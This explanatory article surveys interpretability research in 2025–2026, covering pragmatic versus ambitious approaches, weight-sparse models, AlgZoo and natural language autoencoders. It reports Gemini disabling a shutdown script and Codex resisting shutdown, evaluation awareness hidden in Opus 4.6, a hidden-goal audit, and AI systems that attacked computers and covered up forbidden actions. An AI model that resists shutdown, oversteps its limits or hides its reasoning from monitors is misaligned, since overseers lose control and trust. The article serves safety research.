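Another project, led by Christina Lu, began with the question "What is the Assistant?" and had no definite goal for its first month or two. The researchers eventually found a direction in the activations that seemed to represent the model's assistant persona. It was only then that they turned this into a task, such as testing whether keeping the direction strong makes the model harder to manipulate.

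The DeepMind team thinks Lindsey's group can work this way because it has unusually good judgement and is among the first to see the internals of new models, where there is a lot to find. It doubts that many of its readers are in the same position. But the team's own leading example is better evidence for using simple methods and testing findings than for choosing a proxy task at the start.

### Gemini and the shutdown script

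In the team's second example, simple methods alone were enough. Gemini 2.5 Pro was solving maths problems in a command-line environment when it learned that it would be shut down before it finished. The model sometimes disabled the environment's shutdown script, even when the instructions included "please let us shut you down". The team wanted to know whether this was real misalignment or had a harmless explanation.

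The team began by reading the model's reasoning, and Nanda described the findings in a July 2025 interview with the podcaster Robert Wiblin. The reasoning cited the instruction to solve ten problems, which the model could not do if it was shut down. Sometimes it also raised the possibility that the script was a puzzle the user wanted solved. The team suspected that the model was confused about which instruction took priority, so it changed the prompt to state that allowing the shutdown mattered more than finishing the task. The resistance disappeared, and it also disappeared when the prompt stated that another model would finish the problems. The model complied even when the team told it that it would be deleted and replaced, which is hard to reconcile with a drive for self-preservation.

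The new prompts are stronger evidence here than the models' written reasoning, since models do not always write down what influences them. Nanda mentioned a study in which models gave contradictory answers to reversed versions of the same question and invented a plausible argument for each. The explanation may also apply only to Gemini. Palisade, a research group, later found that some of OpenAI's Codex models occasionally resisted shutdown even with the clarified instructions. The DeepMind team could not examine those models and could only speculate that they treat disabling the script as a coding puzzle.

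### Objections and replies

In a comment on the Google DeepMind post, Dan Hendrycks, director of the Center for AI Safety, thanked Nanda for changing course openly but said the outcome had been entirely foreseeable. He noted that he had left interpretability out of *Unsolved Problems in ML Safety*, his earlier list of research priorities, and linked to an article in which he calls the search for mechanistic interpretability misguided. He attributed its long dominance partly to "genius worship" of Chris Olah, an Anthropic co-founder who did much to start the field. The team's disappointing results support his view of complete reverse-engineering, but they do not show that working with internals is useless. On the Sonnet problem, the DeepMind team could not think of a method likely to do better than steering.

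The team acknowledges that people can game a proxy. A lie detector that reacts only to reasoning like "I should lie now" would score perfectly on a dataset of such reasoning but miss any competent liar. The team proposes to keep looking for ways that success on the proxy could fail to bring progress toward the North Star, and to replace the proxy when that happens.

One commenter raised a version of the problem that is harder to fix. Prefilling extracts secrets well from current models, but this may be because those models do not guard against it. The commenter suggested training a model to know about such attacks and testing the method on it. One of the post's authors agreed that model organisms are useful for narrow questions like this, but preferred real models wherever they show the relevant behaviour. The commenter's point is awkward for method minimalism, because the simple methods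 that work best on today's models could be the first to fail on more capable ones, and testing only today's models would not reveal this.

In 2026 the blogger Yogesh argued in *The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap* that pragmatic researchers do slow, expensive work on a model's internals but must compete with black-box methods that are faster and cheaper. Yogesh predicted that the projects that survive will be those that improved a metric, whether or not anyone learned how the model works. Yogesh's example is a method in which one language model describes another's activations in words. The descriptions may be useful, but they can include things that are not in the activations, and nobody can trace which part of an activation led to which part of a description.

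The post partly answers Yogesh's objection in advance. It requires a comparison with baselines mainly when researchers propose a new method. An explanation only has to make correct, nontrivial predictions and be relevant to safety. But the team thinks most of interpretability's useful contributions to safety so far have been methods. By its standards, a true and surprising account of a small model would count for little. The objection still stands for anyone who values such an account for its own sake, or expects it to be useful in ways nobody can specify yet. The DeepMind team holds neither view, and was content to stop once reading Gemini's reasoning and rewording the prompt had explained the resistance.

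Richard Ngo, a safety researcher formerly at OpenAI, objected to the demand for a theory of change. He argued that open-ended curiosity often drives important discoveries, and that their uses are nearly impossible to predict. In his view, Newton and Darwin could not have said how their theories would change the world, especially before they had them, and a ten-year deadline would have made things worse. The team replied that this might be true. Its members disagree about how much undirected work there should be, but they think researchers already do more of it than its value justifies, because they enjoy it. Newton and Darwin were also chosen as examples because they succeeded, so their cases don't show how often such work leads nowhere.

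Ngo also complained that AI safety more broadly had largely given up on understanding intelligence. He feared that pragmatic interpretability would start as engineering and drift towards producing evidence to persuade politicians and company leaders. Rohin Shah, a Google DeepMind researcher whose views had influenced the post, replied that nearly all progress comes from what Ngo called engineering, a category that includes much of academic science. He expected such work to reduce the risk substantially. Ngo clarified that he did not think everyone would die without a deep theory of intelligence. He thought that only principled work is reliably beneficial, and that engineering would help only if people got lucky. Shah answered that this standard of reliability was too high, because any part of the field, including the scientific part, has at least a 10 per cent chance of making things worse.

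They did not settle this, and Leo Gao published a defence of the ambitious programme four days after the post. How much people are willing to rely on partial measures depends on which problem they have in mind. In a companion post, the Google DeepMind team recommends gathering evidence about one suspicious action at a time to establish whether the model was scheming or merely confused. The team considers this far more achievable than proving a model aligned, though it acknowledges that this would not tell developers what to do about a model that seems aligned but could be deceiving them.

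## The defence of full understanding, and Anthropic's change of priorities in 2026

Leo Gao, a member of OpenAI's interpretability team, wanted the field to keep trying to understand networks fully. In *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* (5 December 2025), which gave his own opinion and not the team's, he raised the case of a model that seems aligned but could be deceiving its developers.

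An honest model and a scheming one may behave alike, so behavioural tests distinguish them slowly, if at all. Gao compares such tests to debugging a program with print statements. Each printed message reveals only a little, and the programmer can hold on to a wrong assumption for a long time. A debugger shows the program's internal state, which can expose several wrong assumptions at once.

Gao also expects AGI to look very different from today's models. Researchers who know why a safety method works have a better idea of which changes would break it. Working without that knowledge is like flipping settings until broken software runs again. He thinks many pragmatic methods will definitely fail at some point, and that their users are hoping they last long enough.

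The debugging argument supports looking inside models, but not necessarily understanding them fully. Anthropic steered Claude Sonnet 4.5 with a vector made from two prompts, and this also helped to separate explanations that behaviour alone could not. The argument about future systems supports ambitious work more clearly, because researchers can find a vector that works on one model without knowing when it will stop working. But this argument assumes that knowledge of today's networks will apply to very different ones, which nobody can check yet.

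### Gao's measures of progress

The Google DeepMind team uses proxy tasks to get empirical feedback on its research. Gao thinks ambitious researchers also have good ways to check their work. To check an explanation of a latent or neuron, a researcher uses the explanation alone to simulate when it activates, then replaces the real values in the model with the simulated ones. If the explanation is good, the model should perform about as well as before. To check a circuit, the researcher removes everything outside it, as in the study of GPT-2 small. A stricter version, causal scrubbing, replaces activations with ones from other inputs wherever the explanation implies that this should make no difference.

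Gao admits that every existing technique scores "precisely zero" on the strongest measures researchers can devise. Researchers therefore use weaker measures and try to tighten them over time. This doesn't worry him much, since AI capabilities have advanced very quickly even though AGI is hard to define. But a test on which every method scores zero can't show which method is better, so researchers have to rely on the weaker measures to guide their work. SAE researchers had already relied on one such measure, reconstruction error, with disappointing results. Gao also thinks the incentives are poor, because a circuit that passes a stricter test may look no more impressive than an older one, so few people want to write the paper. He asks the field to value rigour more.

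### Models with most weights set to zero

Much of Gao's optimism comes from OpenAI's experiments in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025). The researchers trained new, small language models and forced most of their weights to be zero, rather than analysing an ordinary model. Each neuron then has few connections, so there are fewer paths to trace.

To isolate a circuit, the researchers picked a simple task and pruned the model down to the smallest circuit that could still do it, replacing everything they removed with its average value. They did the same with ordinary "dense" models that predicted text about equally well. The circuits in the sparse models were, on average, roughly 16 times smaller. The researchers could make a circuit as accurate as they liked by keeping more connections. When they removed only the circuit, a tiny fraction of the model, performance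 on the task fell severely.

The heads in GPT-2 small's indirect-object circuit have 1,664 channels in total. Gao reports explaining behaviours of roughly similar complexity with about half a dozen channels and neurons, and says that fully understanding such a circuit often takes only a day. Gao's test is also slightly stricter, because the averages for the sparse models came from the whole range of pretraining text. Those for GPT-2 small came from sentences like the ones in the task, so they preserved whatever such sentences have in common.

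Gao concedes that the comparison is uneven, because his team built models to be easy to explain while the GPT-2 team explained an existing one. Training a model from scratch is also expensive, and Gao accepts that the approach cannot scale to frontier models on its own. He guesses that researchers could extend it to existing models using "bridges", linear maps that convert between the activations of a sparse model and a dense one. The OpenAI researchers trained a sparse model together with such bridges, so that a mixture of sparse and dense layers still predicted text well. Gao suggests using bridges to explain a dense model on one narrow kind of text. He also hopes for an interpretable model on the level of GPT-1, OpenAI's 2018 language model, from which researchers could learn how to make an interpretable GPT-2.

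Gao adds that randomly chosen neurons and connections in the sparse models are generally much harder to interpret than those in the isolated circuits. However, *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) reports that a substantial fraction of the connections (nonzero weights) in such models can be explained individually, which is not true of dense models. This supports the method, but the models that companies deploy are not sparse in this way.

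In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, Nick Cammarata, a researcher at the interpretability company Goodfire, proposes that ordinary networks may not need such treatment. He helped to find the circuit in an image model that first suggested superposition, and now thinks he and Chris Olah misread it. From preliminary checks of Qwen3-32B, a language model with 32 billion weights, he estimates that roughly 90 per cent of neurons have one main job and about 7 per cent have two related jobs, counting each neuron's positive and negative activity separately. He calls this a working hypothesis, and the figures depend on what counts as one job. If he is right, researchers can study neurons directly and need SAEs much less, though they would still have to explain how the neurons work together.

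### AlgZoo

The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a research group, released a set of very small networks in January 2026 as a challenge to ambitious researchers. The networks in ARC's *AlgZoo* have between 8 and 1,408 weights and do simple tasks. ARC spent most of its effort on networks that find the position of the second-largest number in a sequence. Such a network reads the numbers x one at a time and updates a list of neuron values h:

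h_new = ReLU(W_hh h_old + W_hi x)

It starts with h at zero. After the last number, it multiplies h by a third matrix, W_oh, to get a score for each position, and its answer is the position with the highest score.

The network for two numbers has two neurons and 10 weights. ARC built a perfect version by hand, with W_hi = (1, −1). The rows of W_hh are (−1, 1) and (1, −1), and the rows of W_oh are (1, −1) and (−1, 1). If the numbers are 3 and 1, the neurons hold (3, 0) after the first number and (0, 2) after the second. The scores are −2 and 2, so the network correctly picks the second position. For any first number a and second number b, the second score minus the first is 2(a − b), so the answer is always right.

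The trained network is slightly less exact. Its scores differ by a₀x₀ − a₁x₁, where a₀ and a₁ are positive and depend on which of six regions the two numbers fall in. In four regions, any difference between a₀ and a₁ causes no errors. In the other two, a₀ and a₁ are equal to within about 1 part in 2,048, so the network fails only when the two numbers are very close together. ARC used this to calculate an error rate of about 1 in 13,000, which is very close to the measured rate.

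For ARC, an explanation is an estimate like this one, which researchers deduce from the weights instead of measuring on examples. As a practical test, the estimate should be at least as accurate as one from running the network on random inputs with the same amount of computing power. Full understanding has a harder test, for which ARC adds up, in bits, how surprising the facts in the explanation are and how surprising the network's accuracy still is once one knows them. The total should be no more than the bits of optimisation that went into selecting the network. For the 10-weight network, the total was about 40 bits, which ARC thinks is plausibly low enough.

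ARC believes it almost fully understands a network with 32 weights, though it is not certain. It does not yet understand a network with 432 weights, which handles ten numbers and is right 95.3 per cent of the time, to the same degree. ARC worked out roughly what 5 of that network's 16 neurons compute. One tracks the largest number so far, excluding the most recent. These findings helped the researchers build a larger network by hand that is 99 per cent accurate, but did not let them estimate the trained network's accuracy as well as random sampling does.

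ARC's standard is much stricter than the usual one, and many interpretability researchers would consider explaining five of the sixteen neurons a success. Still, large language models can easily do these tasks, so anyone who wants to understand such models fully should expect to be able to explain the small networks. The failure also fits Gao's case for sparsity, because the five neurons have few strong connections, while most of the other eleven have many.

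### Is full understanding the right goal?

A commenter on Gao's post thought full understanding was unattainable if it means that a person can answer any question about a model, because models absorb more of the world's detail than anyone can hold in mind. Having plenty of time for each question wouldn't solve this, since a certain answer requires ruling out hidden structure anywhere in the model. A weaker aim is to get much more reliable answers than pragmatic methods give, but the commenter thought self-repair would make even this hard in practice, and saw little reason to call it ambitious rather than pragmatic. The commenter still liked most of the ambitious projects and wanted them to continue, partly because many seemed likely to apply to very different future systems.

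A mathematician asked whether explanations might exist for every small region of the data but not for the data as a whole. The circuits described above don't answer this question, because each covers one narrow task.

Another commenter defended ambitious work by describing what can go wrong when developers act on a signal. Suppose they find a direction in a model's activations that seems to indicate deception, and train the model until the direction no longer appears. The model may have stopped deceiving, or it may deceive in a way that the direction doesn't capture. Using the signal only to decide which training methods to keep is safer, but the commenter thinks this merely slows the problem. With a fuller understanding, developers might find and correct the cause of the deception, and the signal might be harder to evade.

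The argument gives a good reason to expect simple methods to stop working if developers optimise against them. It matters less when developers only use a method to measure a model, as Anthropic did with Sonnet 4.5. No one has shown that ambitious methods would withstand such optimisation better. The commenter expects ambitious methods to need perhaps ten years of effort, possibly with a lot of help from AI.

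*Scalable End-to-End Interpretability* (2025) proposes training an AI assistant to do the work of understanding a model. Researchers would train it on a task that requires knowledge of the model's internals, such as predicting which neurons to switch off to stop a behaviour, and design it so that people can extract what it has learned. In one such system, the Predictive Concept Decoder, an encoder reduces activations to a short list of concepts, and a decoder uses only that list to answer questions about the model's behaviour. Researchers can check many of the answers by experiment and improve the system with more data and computing power.

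On this view, sparse concepts are useful because people can inspect them, whether or not the concepts undo superposition. Under the proposal, only the assistant has to hold all of a model's detail in mind, which no person can do. But people then depend on the assistant's honesty and accuracy, and the claim that it would reach a complete understanding with enough data is only a presumption.

### Anthropic's "MRI for AI"

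Anthropic's interpretability team had long made full understanding its main aim. In April 2025 the company's chief executive, Amodei, described the goal in *The Urgency of Interpretability* as an "MRI for AI", a scan that would probably find a wide range of problems in a model, including tendencies to lie or seek power. He was ready to bet strongly that the field would reach this goal within 5 to 10 years. Anthropic's target was for interpretability to "reliably detect most model problems" by 2027.

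Amodei thought recent work on SAEs and circuits had put the field on the right track. He acknowledged that Anthropic had found only a small fraction of its models' concepts, and that finding them all would not by itself show how to use them. He also worried that AI was advancing too fast, since systems equivalent to a "country of geniuses in a datacenter" might arrive as early as 2026 or 2027. A scan can detect problems without explaining everything, so his goal left room for a less complete approach.

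### Natural language autoencoders

In May 2026 Anthropic published a method of this kind. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) trained language models to describe activations in ordinary words. Like an SAE, a natural language autoencoder (NLA) compresses an activation and then rebuilds it, but the compressed form is a short text instead of a list of latents.

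An NLA has two parts, both of which start as copies of the model under study. The verbaliser takes an activation h and writes a description z. The reconstructor reads only z and tries to produce h again. Training makes the following error small, on average:

L = ‖h − R(z)‖²

Here R(z) is the reconstructor's output. The reconstructor learns by ordinary regression to bring R(z) closer to h. The verbaliser learns by reinforcement learning. It writes several descriptions of the same activation, and training makes the ones that lead to better reconstructions more likely. The researchers update both parts at the same time.

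This objective doesn't require z to be readable, and in some early runs the descriptions became garbled while reconstruction improved. The researchers therefore first trained both parts on Claude Opus 4.5's summaries of the text that produced each activation, and penalised later drift in the wording. The NLAs accounted for about 30 to 40 per cent of the variance in the activations after that first stage, and 60 to 80 per cent by the end. To check for a hidden code, the researchers paraphrased the descriptions or translated them into French. Reconstruction became only slightly worse, so most of the information seemed to be in the ordinary meaning of the words.

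The method helped Anthropic examine Claude Opus 4.6 before release. An early version sometimes replied in Russian to questions in English, and the descriptions repeatedly mentioned a Russian-speaking user well before the reply began. This led the researchers to training examples in which the prompt had been translated into English but the answer was still in the original language.

The descriptions also revealed evaluation awareness that Opus 4.6 did not state. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) reports signs of it in 16 per cent of cases on a test of destructive coding, where the model never mentioned being tested, and on 26 per cent of problems in a popular coding benchmark. The figure for real use of Claude was under 1 per cent. Nobody can directly observe whether the model believes it is in a test, so Fraser-Taliente and colleagues checked the measure indirectly. It fell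 when they steered the model against evaluation awareness, and generally fell when they made the tests more realistic. The measure is better for comparing tests than for estimating the true rate. On a test involving blackmail, it detected less awareness than the model had openly stated, probably because the researchers sampled only 50 tokens from each response.

They also repeated the auditing game with the hidden goal, using an AI agent as the auditor. This time the agent could not search the training data, and the researchers did not train the NLA on that data. According to Anthropic, the agent found the hidden motivation 12 to 15 per cent of the time with an NLA and less than 3 per cent without one, even when it had other interpretability tools. SAEs did not reliably help. This is a real advance over those tools, although the agent still failed in at least 85 per cent of attempts. NLAs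 that read a later layer revealed particular odd behaviours but not the motivation behind them.

The greatest risk is that the verbaliser invents things. Given a passage on Korean history, it named a historical source that the passage did not mention. Broad themes were more often right than specific details, and true claims were more likely to recur across neighbouring tokens. But the researchers could check only claims about the text. A claim that a model suspects a trick cannot be checked this way, so they look for confirmation from other methods. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues share Yogesh's concern that nobody can trace such claims back to parts of the activation, so even a useful NLA does not provide the kind of explanation Gao wants.

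The method also takes a lot of compute, because the verbaliser writes around 500 tokens for each activation. This makes it impractical to read every token of a transcript longer than about ten thousand tokens, or to monitor a large training run. Anthropic has also been working on simpler tools. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, describe an improved "lens" that reads out the concepts in an activation with a single linear map at each layer. In their tests, it revealed the intermediate steps of a model's reasoning more reliably than earlier versions.

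### The December 2026 statement

Anthropic describes its early interpretability work as mapping the internal mechanisms of models, and says it now increasingly applies its methods to real models. Lindsey (2026) explained this change in *Interpretability team priorities update* on 3 December 2026. The team's main long-term project had been to break networks into interpretable components and describe how these interact to produce behaviour. Over the previous year, the team had shifted substantially towards work likely to help AI safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. The Google DeepMind team, by comparison, allows about ten years for its work to help.

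One reason is that black-box monitoring may be getting worse. Developers can read a model's written reasoning, but this helps less if the model can solve problems without writing down the steps. Anthropic found that Claude Mythos 5.2 was much better at this than its earlier models, and OpenAI reported that the reasoning of GPT-6 Astra was harder to monitor than that of GPT-5.6 Sol. Lindsey concludes that white-box monitoring has become more urgent.

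Developers also have more real misbehaviour to explain. Claude and other AI systems have attacked real people's computer systems and tried to cover up actions they were not allowed to take. Investigators want to know what a model was "thinking" when it acted, and the interpretability team has put significant effort into such cases, including one from a test by the UK AI Security Institute.

Finally, Lindsey writes that alignment training "often generalizes poorly". Anthropic's attempts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts, so good results in training may be weak evidence of how the model will act elsewhere.

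These reasons for doing more applied work now would hold even if full understanding were possible in the long run. They differ from the DeepMind team's reasons, which had more to do with disappointing results. Anthropic's team still does basic science, studying how models think, at several levels of abstraction, and how what they learn in training generalises. Anthropic wants to use the work on generalisation to predict how a change in training will affect a model's alignment before it makes the change.
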